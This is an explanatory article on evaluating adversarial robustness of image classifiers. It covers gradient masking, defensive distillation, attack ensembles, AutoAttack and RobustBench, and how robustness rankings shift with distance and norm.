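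The ImageNet results are harder to explain. On a ResNet-18, the penalty increased robustness to PGD and Carlini-Wagner but made no visible difference under white noise. Hoffman and colleagues guess that the network already resisted noise well. But near a flat boundary the noise distance is a fixed multiple of the minimal distance, so moving the boundary outwards should increase both distances. Perhaps noise meets the boundary so far from the image that the flat approximation no longer applies, or the penalty may have made the gradient attacks worse at finding nearby errors. An attack that does not use the gradient could distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment was also preliminary, with a single training run per setting and an untuned Carlini-Wagner attack.

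In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba got encouraging results with a related method that penalises the gradient of the loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their model reached 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for adversarial training with three-step PGD, and the result depended on using smooth activation functions.

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues attacked a network from that paper. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, their combination of attacks left 54.1% of images correctly classified, and AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, left 53.9%. At an L2 budget of 3.0, their combination left 15.5% and AutoAttack left 20.3%. Scionis and colleagues list the network as adversarially trained, so these figures may not show what a gradient penalty achieves by itself.

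### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016. It uses a temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives to every class for each training image.
3. Train a second network at the same temperature to reproduce those probabilities.
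4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks with the methods they had designed for ordinary networks and succeeded on every image.

The defence had worked because of a rounding error. The second network has to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual to give sensible probabilities after they are divided by 100. In the earlier example of a handwritten 3, logits of 7.1 for "3" and 4.6 for "8" would become 710 and 460. At T = 1, the probability of "8" is then about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A 32-bit number cannot hold anything so small, so the computer stores zero for "8" and exactly one for "3". The cross-entropy and its gradient are then both zero, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no direction in which to change the image.

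Dividing all the logits by 100 never changes which is highest, so the decision boundary has not moved. An attacker can therefore divide the logits before computing the gradient. In the example, this restores a probability of 7.6% for "8" and a usable gradient. Hoffman and colleagues' distilled network appeared robust to FGSM and PGD at T = 1 but proved fragile when they attacked it this way, at T = 100.

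Carlini-Wagner avoids the problem because its penalty uses the difference between two logits. That difference is 250 here and has an ordinary gradient. Carlini-Wagner would therefore rank far ahead of PGD on a distilled network, but almost entirely because of its loss function. Giving PGD a logit-based loss would close most of the gap.

### Training on FGSM images

Adversarial training is only as good as the attack that supplies the training images. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and tested each version at a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale:

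| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which is suspicious because an attack should make the task harder. FGSM computes its change from the correct label and always produces the same pattern for a given image and budget. The network can learn to recognise this pattern and infer the label from it, which is called label leaking. PGD produces different patterns and fools the network on every image.

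If the sign of a network's gradient leads away from nearby errors, FGSM's line search continues until it meets a distant boundary, or it never succeeds. Any distance it did find would be much larger than the smallest change that fools the network.

One-step training does not always fail this way. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter started FGSM from a random point and chose the step size carefully. Their CIFAR-10 network kept about 46% accuracy under PGD, while the version without a random start kept 0%. PGD accuracy could collapse within a single pass through the training data while FGSM accuracy stayed high, so anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have missed it. On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues found that a network by Wong and colleagues kept 27.2% accuracy at 4/255, which means much of its robustness survived a far stronger test.

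Training on FGSM images may also have widened the gap between FGSM and PGD on Hoffman and colleagues' three defended networks, although FGSM ranked behind PGD on the undefended ones too.

### Gradient masking

Distillation and FGSM training both leave the network with gradients that are of little use to an attacker. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for this problem in nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading conference. The inventors of all nine claimed, without proof, that their defences could withstand an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's inventors had set for the attacker.

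Five results show the size of the change:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
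| PixelDefend, which cleans the image first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero except at the steps between levels, where it is undefined. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. To get around it, they run the network normally in the forward pass and replace each step with a smooth ramp in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many iterations it still leads to a change that fools the classifier. Using the ramp in both passes works much worse, because the attack then optimises against a different network.

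Adversarial training did not make the encoding robust. The inventors had trained against their own, weaker attack on the encoded values, and accuracy under the new attack was 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which used no encoding, was 47% accurate under attack.

Attackers need a different method against defences that use randomness. One such defence resizes each image by a random amount and pads it at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Another defence randomly switches off units inside the network, and its inventors had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by averaging ten gradients at every step.

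PixelDefend passes the image through a long chain of computations, so the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back. Its inventors had therefore considered a full attack too difficult. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by approximating the backward pass, much as they had done for the thermometer code.

Athalye and colleagues obtained these results with otherwise familiar attacks, using PGD in L-infinity and Carlini-Wagner's method in L2, with 100 to 10,000 iterations. They think the choice of optimiser matters far less than using an iterative attack. Almost all the improvement came from giving the attack a useful gradient.

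### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed k-winners-take-all in 2020. It replaces a network's ReLUs with a rule that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, a layer with values of 0.50 and 0.49 outputs (0.50, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 0.51, the output jumps to (0, 0.51). The gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump, because it describes only how the 0.50 would change.

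In a large network, such jumps occur throughout the space around an image, so the gradient is accurate only over very small distances. Each PGD step crosses several jumps, and the gradient at the new point bears little relation to the previous one.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke the defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They estimated the average slope around each image from the network's outputs at many random nearby points. This works for the same reason that comparing two points several steps apart shows that a staircase climbs, even though each step is flat. An ordinary iterative attack using these estimates instead of the exact gradient fooled the network on almost every CIFAR-10 image.

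The paper broke thirteen defences, although most of their inventors had tried to adapt their own attacks to them. No single method worked on all thirteen, which is the main reason a stronger general-purpose attack cannot replace one designed for the defence. If the gradient is zero, PGD ends where it began even after 10,000 steps, and a better step-size rule or more values of c cannot help.

Scionis and colleagues' combined attacks came closer to the best known distances than AutoAttack did on most networks. But because every attack in the set follows gradients, they acknowledge that the method does not faithfully test defences that hide their gradients or contain steps without a derivative.

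### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack fails on some images even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds fooling changes where gradient attacks find none.
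- A much larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

The original tests of thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. Changes computed on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack reduced it only to 80%.

Running all the attacks in the 2019 ranking checks for several of these signs at once. If FGSM fools a network with smaller changes than PGD, or white noise does better than either, something has probably gone wrong with the search. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, noise did almost as well as the iterated gradient attack. The same signs can also come from an ordinary fault in the attack, such as the untuned settings that may explain Carlini-Wagner's failures on Hoffman and colleagues' ResNet-18. In both cases, the reported distances are longer than the smallest change that would fool the network.

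A network that shows none of the five signs may still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might be incomplete, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues study defences that inject random noise into the network and conclude that the signs do not catch every case.

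Pintor and colleagues took another approach in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022). They examine how the attack behaves while it runs, in addition to whether it succeeds, and match each problem with a remedy:

| What the attack's run shows | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or missing | Use a smooth replacement in the backward pass |
| The network's answer for the same image keeps changing | Average over many random draws |
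| The attack fooled the network along the way but returned a later image that does not | Return the best image found |
| The loss is still improving when the attack stops | Take more steps or change the step size |
| The change fools the model that supplied the gradients but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack fails with no limit on the change | Change the loss or the starting point |

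These checks are useful for distances as well as success rates. If an attack stops while its loss is still improving, the measured distance may be several times too long, and readers can't tell this from the number alone. A long distance is more convincing if extra steps, new starting points and a gradient-free attack all fail to shorten it.

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time. A network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second, if the input changes are the same size.

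### Confidence-calibrated training

Some defences change what counts as a successful attack. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) trains a network to become less confident as an image moves away from a clean one, then rejects any image whose highest class probability is below a threshold. The threshold, 0.85 on MNIST, is chosen to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly.

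Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give the correct class a high probability on attacked images. Confidence-calibrated training instead mixes the correct answer with an even spread over all K classes:

target = λ · (correct class) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰

With ten classes, the targets are as follows:

| Size of the change, as a share of ε | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
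|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 0.25 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.1009 | 0.0999 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At half the budget, the correct class is supposed to lead by a probability of only 0.001, so a very small error by the network can put another class ahead. An attack therefore succeeds very easily if any change of label counts as success, but the system rejects the image because the wrong class has a probability of only about 10%.

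Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network of this kind in July 2026 and counted any change of label as a success. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% at the standard budgets of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. AutoAttack needed fewer than 200 queries per image because the network misclassified almost every image immediately. The result is correct for the network without its rejection rule, but it is weak evidence about the complete system, which would probably have rejected many of the altered images.

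The effect of rejection is clearest in Stutz and colleagues' MNIST results. They ran PGD at a budget of 0.3 with two objectives. One was the usual cross-entropy, which lowers the probability of the correct class. The other was the highest probability of any wrong class, which an attacker must raise to get past the rejection threshold.

| PGD objective | Errors without rejection | Errors with rejection |
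|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Confidence in a wrong class | 45.9% | 7.1% |

The ranking of the two attacks reverses when the criterion for success changes. Cross-entropy is the better objective for changing the label, but it is nearly useless against the complete system. Testing the defence with standard PGD would have given an error rate of 0.2%, about 1/35 of the rate obtained with the adapted version.

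A minimum-norm attack should likewise look for the shortest change that gives some wrong class a probability above the threshold. One way to do this is to raise Carlini-Wagner's confidence setting κ, which is normally zero when measuring distance. If only two classes matter, a probability of 0.85 requires the wrong class's logit to lead by about 1.7. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea against one of the nine ICLR defences, a detector that measures how far an image lies from its neighbours. High-confidence changes got past the detector even though the attack took no account of it.

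With rejection included, the defence has a mixed record on CIFAR-10. In tests by Stutz and colleagues, its error rate at an L-infinity budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255) was 68.4%, higher than the 62.7% for the comparable adversarially trained network and the 43.5% for TRADES, which used a larger network. The defence did better than adversarial training against kinds of change that the network had not been trained on. At an L2 budget of 2, its error rate was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for adversarial training.

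Those figures depend heavily on how hard the attacker searches. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, PGD produced an error rate of 5% with 200 steps and 22.8% with 1,000. Doubling the steps to 2,000 barely increased it. With 2,000 steps from a random point instead of the clean image, the rate was only 5.2%, so following the usual advice to use random starts would have hidden most of the errors. Seven attacks, with 84 runs in total, gave a combined error rate of 39.1%, compared with 23.6% for the best single run. On an adversarially trained network, these figures were 56.0% and 52.1%.

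Stutz and colleagues take the wide gap as evidence that their defence is harder to break. The gap is also a reason to expect that a better attack would find more errors.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points to a possible weakness in the defence. Training controls the probability of the true class, but the rejection rule uses the highest probability of any class. On a misclassified image these belong to different classes, and the highest probability is not guaranteed to be low.

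These accuracy figures also leave out the problems that rejection can cause. A self-driving car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed sign has not misclassified it, but may need a person to take over. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) tested how small a change could cause a rejection on MNIST. The confidence-calibrated system kept 75.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 when rejecting an altered image counted as safe, but for 99.3% of test images, a change of at most 0.02 per pixel could make it reject the image. An attacker who only wants the system to stop answering would therefore need a change about a twentieth as large as the budget at which the defence looked strong. Chen and colleagues propose penalising rejections, more heavily when the change is smaller. On CIFAR-10, a defence they designed with such penalties in mind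 reduced the total loss from errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods, against both the kind of attack used in training and kinds the network had not seen.

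## Why the order of networks changes with distance and norm

Researchers also use the distances that attacks find to rank networks by robustness. A weak attack can spoil such a ranking, but a perfect attack would not settle it either, because one network can be more robust at small distances and another at large ones. Here are invented minimal fooling distances in L2 for five images on two networks:

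| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

At a distance of 0.5, network A has a robust accuracy of 100% and network B has 60%. At 0.75, both have 60%. At 0.95, A has fallen to 20% while B still has 60%. Their accuracy-distance curves cross, so which network is more robust depends on the distance at which they are compared.

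*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* gives a real case. It ran PGD in L-infinity on small CIFAR-10 networks that shared one design but had different training. These are their robust accuracies:

| Training method | At 1/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training with a penalty that widens margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
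| Training for provable robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty meant to cover every norm | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255, and both distances are within the range papers typically use for CIFAR-10 (up to 10/255). Testing at a few more distances would help in practice, but it would not guarantee that the ranking holds at untested distances. The paper proves that for any two finite lists of distances with no value in common, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every distance on the first list and the other is more robust at every distance on the second.

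Training for a fixed distance may itself make the curves cross. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the curves of networks trained for an L-infinity distance of 0.1 change slope at about 0.1. Training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the distance at which the networks would later be evaluated, similar to network A, whose five distances are all slightly above 0.5.

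### One distance for everyone

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless uses a single distance per norm for each dataset. Its public leaderboard ranks defended networks by robust accuracy at 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls *RobustBench* the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

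The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. APGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step size, with cross-entropy as the loss.
2. APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio as the loss.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at particular wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's outputs but no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. The software documentation by Croce and colleagues gives an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which a defended network classified 46 correctly. Ordinary PGD left 29 correct at 8/255. The first APGD run left 27, and the second fooled one more.

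The main argument for this arrangement is that it makes results comparable. Without it, each team picks its own attack, settings and distance, and has little reason to pick ones that make its defence look bad. Croce and colleagues run the test themselves, and AutoAttack has no settings to tune. One network whose inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy kept only 18.5% under AutoAttack. A common test also makes it possible to track progress. The top CIFAR-10 entry in L-infinity had 66.6% robust accuracy in 2021, and a network from 2024 has 73.7%.

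The attacker knows the whole network and may make any change up to a set distance. Croce and colleagues take this distance from earlier papers and consider it small enough to leave the true class unchanged. Whether it is small enough depends on the images. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* measured the closest pair of images from different classes in several datasets. In L-infinity, the closest pair is 0.88 apart on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. An image halfway between the two traffic signs is 0.035 from each, so no classifier can classify both signs correctly under every change of that size. That distance is only slightly above the 8/255 (0.031) used for CIFAR-10.

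Testing at one distance can also take little computation, because the attack on each image can stop once it fools the network. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack needed fewer than 200 queries per image on the weakest networks and up to 7,566 on the most robust.

A standard test can't include every defence. Croce and colleagues exclude networks whose gradients are zero, networks that use randomness and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because testing these would require attacks built for each defence. They say such attacks cannot be standardised, but RobustBench accepts results from them and publishes the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, which suggests that the gradients were misleading. The network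 with 18.5% robust accuracy triggered this warning, and 30 restarts of Square Attack then lowered the figure to 7.4%.

### Thirty networks at every distance

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published an alternative that measures the whole curve. They tested 30 defended networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each network and norm. They covered the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, whereas RobustBench's leaderboards cover only L2 and L-infinity.

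Scionis and colleagues use only minimum-norm attacks, so a single run gives the complete curve. The pool includes DDN, FMN and ALMA, as well as PDGD and PDPGD, which adjust the weight on the penalty as they run. They added APGD_min, their own version of APGD that adjusts the permitted distance during a single run, as FMN does. Most attacks can also start from five random points, and all of them can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

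Running every attack would take a lot of computation, so the researchers built combinations of attacks, called ensembles, limited to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. For each image, an ensemble keeps the smallest change that any of its members found.

A greedy procedure divides the queries among the attacks. It starts with no attacks and compares every way of giving one attack more queries, up to 1,000 per run. It makes the change that raises the average optimality score most per added query, and repeats this until the queries run out or no change improves the score. For example, if 400 more queries for an attack already in the ensemble would add 0.8 points, and the first 100 queries for a new attack would add 0.5, the procedure adds the new attack, because that gains 0.5 points per hundred queries instead of 0.2. It never takes queries back, so it may miss the best combination.

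The largest L2 ensemble gives 6,100 queries to PDGD, 3,000 to ALMA and 2,900 to APGD_min. DDN gets none, although in AttackBench it tied for first in L2 on CIFAR-10 and led on ImageNet. An attack that does well alone probably adds little when the others already find similar changes. ALMA failed badly on some of AttackBench's networks, but it is useful here because other attacks succeed where it fails. Carlini-Wagner was not in the pool, so the study doesn't show where it would rank.

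Scionis and colleagues used the procedure to choose ensembles on 17 of the networks and kept the other 13 for testing. Average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks was not specific to the first 17.

### Against AutoAttack

The comparison with AutoAttack gave different results in each norm. The ensembles in the table have 12,000 queries. "At least as strong" means an equal or higher optimality score for the whole curve, or an equal or lower robust accuracy at the standard distance.

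| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard distance | Mean robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 networks | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack stayed slightly ahead in L-infinity at the standard distance, where researchers use it most. The ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack on 13 of the 30 networks in that setting, compared with 29 in L2 and 20 in L1.

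The whole-curve column is somewhat biased towards the ensembles. AutoAttack doesn't return a smallest distance, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten distances per network and joined the results with straight lines. AutoAttack looks weaker than it is wherever the real curve falls below one of these lines. The standard-distance figures don't have this problem. If anything, they favour AutoAttack, which is designed for a single distance.

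Measuring a whole curve of accuracy against distance can take fewer queries than measuring one point on it. On one robust CIFAR-10 network in L2, AutoAttack used 7,006 queries per image to measure accuracy at the standard distance alone, and left 71.1%. The smallest ensemble measured the whole curve with at most 4,000 queries per image and left 70.5% at that distance. AutoAttack needs far fewer queries on networks that almost any attack can fool.

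### The network labelled I3

The largest difference in L2 was on the ImageNet network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, which Scionis and colleagues label I3. At a distance of 3.0, its robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, but 16.8% under the ensemble with 4,000 queries, 15.7% with 8,000 and 15.5% with 12,000. AutoAttack had therefore missed changes that fool the network for almost a quarter of the images counted as robust.

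Scionis and colleagues list I3 as adversarially trained against L-infinity changes, but this appears to be a mistake. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on clean photographs only, with this loss:

0.8 × cross-entropy + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × ‖g‖₁

Here g is the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries, ε is 4/255 and σ adjusts for the pixel scale. In the linear approximation, FGSM raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁. The penalty therefore targets the weakness that an L-infinity attack exploits, without running an attack during training.

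RobustBench's tables contain two networks from that paper, with robust accuracies of 51.6% and 53.8% in L-infinity. The first figure matches the paper's result for the gradient penalty; its result for adversarial training is higher. I3 seems to be the second, larger network because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.9%, though 1,000 images are too few to be sure. Either way, I3 was very probably trained with the gradient penalty and without adversarial training.

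However, the training method doesn't seem to explain AutoAttack's error. On three adversarially trained ImageNet networks by Singh and colleagues, the largest ensemble also lowered robust accuracy in L2 by 3.0 to 4.2 points. AutoAttack may be weaker in L2 on large images. I3 ranks fifth of the ten ImageNet networks at this distance under either test, so the better attack changed its estimated robustness but not its rank.

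### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank networks without choosing a distance, Scionis and colleagues compare each curve with a "defence frontier". For every image, the frontier takes the largest fooling distance that any network in the pool achieved. The index is then

Defense Optimality Index = area under the network's curve / area under the frontier's curve

For the two invented networks, the frontier's distances are 0.6, 0.7, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.0, with a mean of 1.14. The area under a curve equals the mean distance, which is 0.8 for network A and 1.0 for network B. Dividing these by 1.14 gives indices of 70% and 88%, so B ranks first.

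The range of distances extends to the point where the frontier's curve reaches zero, so it includes every distance in the pool. The index therefore ranks networks by their mean fooling distance, and the frontier only rescales the numbers. The mean gives most weight to images far from the boundary. If the range stopped at 0.8, the areas would be 0.74 for A and 0.60 for B, and A would rank first. Instead of using one chosen distance, the index weights all of them in a particular way, which may not suit someone who cares mainly about small changes. Scionis and colleagues likewise advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

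The rankings barely depended on the number of queries allowed. For six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

More queries can only lower a network's curve, which makes it possible to reject a weak candidate early. If a new network's curve at 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve at 12,000, the new network will still rank lower after the remaining 8,000 queries. This assumes that the established network's curve is accurate. An attack outside the ensemble might lower that curve too and reverse the order.

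### How far the ranks moved

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by AutoAttack's results at each of ten distances. In L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places as the distance varied. In L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places.

Some of these changes in rank reflect very small differences in accuracy. At the standard L2 distance, six of the CIFAR-10 networks had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a change of about three percentage points could move a network five places. With 1,000 images, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, although testing all the networks on the same images would cancel part of that error when comparing them.

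Other reversals are too large to dismiss. At an L2 distance of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes had 71.1% robust accuracy, while one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together had 58.9%. The second network overtook the first at larger distances, and its Defense Optimality Index is slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%. A network can therefore lead another by 12 points on a leaderboard even though its mean distance is slightly shorter.

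The standard distance has more support in L-infinity, where Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of networks whose order reversed at larger distances. Most changes of order in L-infinity probably happen at shorter distances, where accuracy on clean images matters more. At distance zero, even an undefended network can rank above the most robust one. RobustBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.7% for the most robust entry, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0%.

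### From one norm to another

Linear classifiers show why networks can rank differently in L2 and L-infinity. For a linear classifier with margin m and weights w, the smallest change that fools it has size m/‖w‖₂ in L2 and m/‖w‖₁ in L-infinity. If an MNIST classifier uses only one pixel, the two distances are equal, say 0.5. If all 784 weights have the same size, the L2 distance is 28 times the L-infinity distance, for example 2.8 and 0.1. The second classifier is then more robust than the first in L2 but less robust in L-infinity.

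Training against one kind of change produces similar specialists among deep networks. The table gives the ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by Defense Optimality Index:

| Norm used in training | L0 rank | L1 rank | L2 rank | L-infinity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
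| L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The best network in L-infinity ranks in the bottom half in every other norm. Someone who picked the top network from an L-infinity leaderboard alone would get one that is comparatively weak against changes to a few pixels. Training against three norms at once gave good results in L0 and L1 but only 15th place in L-infinity.

These networks also differ in design and training data, but the one in the second row has a close counterpart. The same team trained another ResNet-18 against L-infinity changes. The L2-trained network ranks first in L2 and 12th in L-infinity, while the L-infinity-trained one ranks 13th in L2 and ninth in L-infinity.

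On ImageNet, the order of networks changes less from norm to norm. The three networks by Singh and colleagues rank in the top four in every norm. But Scionis and colleagues list all ten ImageNet networks as defended against L-infinity changes, so the pool contains no networks specialized for other norms that could change the order.

### The dispute over what to report

Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting the whole curve instead of "point-wise" measures at one distance. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* recommends the curve as the standard tool, and Scionis and colleagues want it to replace leaderboards with a fixed distance. The 2020 paper names the computation required as the main obstacle, which the 4,000-query ensembles have made less serious. When two networks' curves cross, neither network is better at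 every distance, so anyone choosing between them still has to decide which distances matter. On a leaderboard, that choice is public and fixed in advance.

A more basic objection is that real attackers seldom need a small change at all. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that most papers on defences hand the attacker a particular image and allow only slight changes to it. They sort more realistic attackers by what each must preserve:

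- The change must be impossible for a person to notice.
- The content must survive, but the change may be obvious.
- The input must look genuine, but the attacker may create it from nothing.
- The input must contain a certain kind of content, such as a working piece of malware.
- Anything is allowed.

Gilmer and colleagues' example of the second kind is someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match who wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with cropping, a large border or a film of a television screen. Pirates already use these tricks, and all of them are very large changes in L2 or L-infinity. When someone disguises their face to impersonate another person, there may be no original image to measure a change from. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a paper which claims to improve security should name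 at least one realistic situation that fits its rules.

This is a strong argument against treating robust accuracy at 8/255 as a measure of security, but a weaker one against using the distance to describe the network. An accuracy-distance curve shows how far the test images lie from the network's decision boundary, whether or not any attacker would use the smallest change that works. Gilmer and colleagues criticize work motivated by security and accept that there are other reasons to study small changes. RobustBench lists several, including obtaining networks that adapt better to new tasks and are easier to interpret.

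Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient", and warn that a good result on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in use. Such robustness is necessary against an attacker who controls every pixel, since anyone allowed large changes may also make small ones. It is less clearly necessary when the attacker can only crop a video or put on a mask.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, raises the separate problem that distances around known images give little assurance about how a machine will handle new ones, because nobody can predict all future inputs. A large test set partly solves this if the new images resemble those in the set, but a car will also encounter scenes unlike any of them.

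The third option is to measure average behaviour when nobody is attacking. RobustBench's separate leaderboards for this give a network's accuracy on images with noise, blur, fog and similar damage, averaged over types and severities. Networks can rank very differently on worst-case and average behaviour. In heavy fog, an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of images correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for three networks defended against L-infinity changes.

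Fog is an exception, because adversarial training improves average accuracy over all the types of damage. The undefended network averages 73.5%, while a network by Rebuffi and colleagues that defends against L-infinity changes averages 82.8%, and their L2 version averages 88.2%. But the leading entry, which comes from research on compressing networks, reaches 92.8%. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the smallest change that fools a classifier, since that distance can differ greatly between classifiers with the same error rate in noise.
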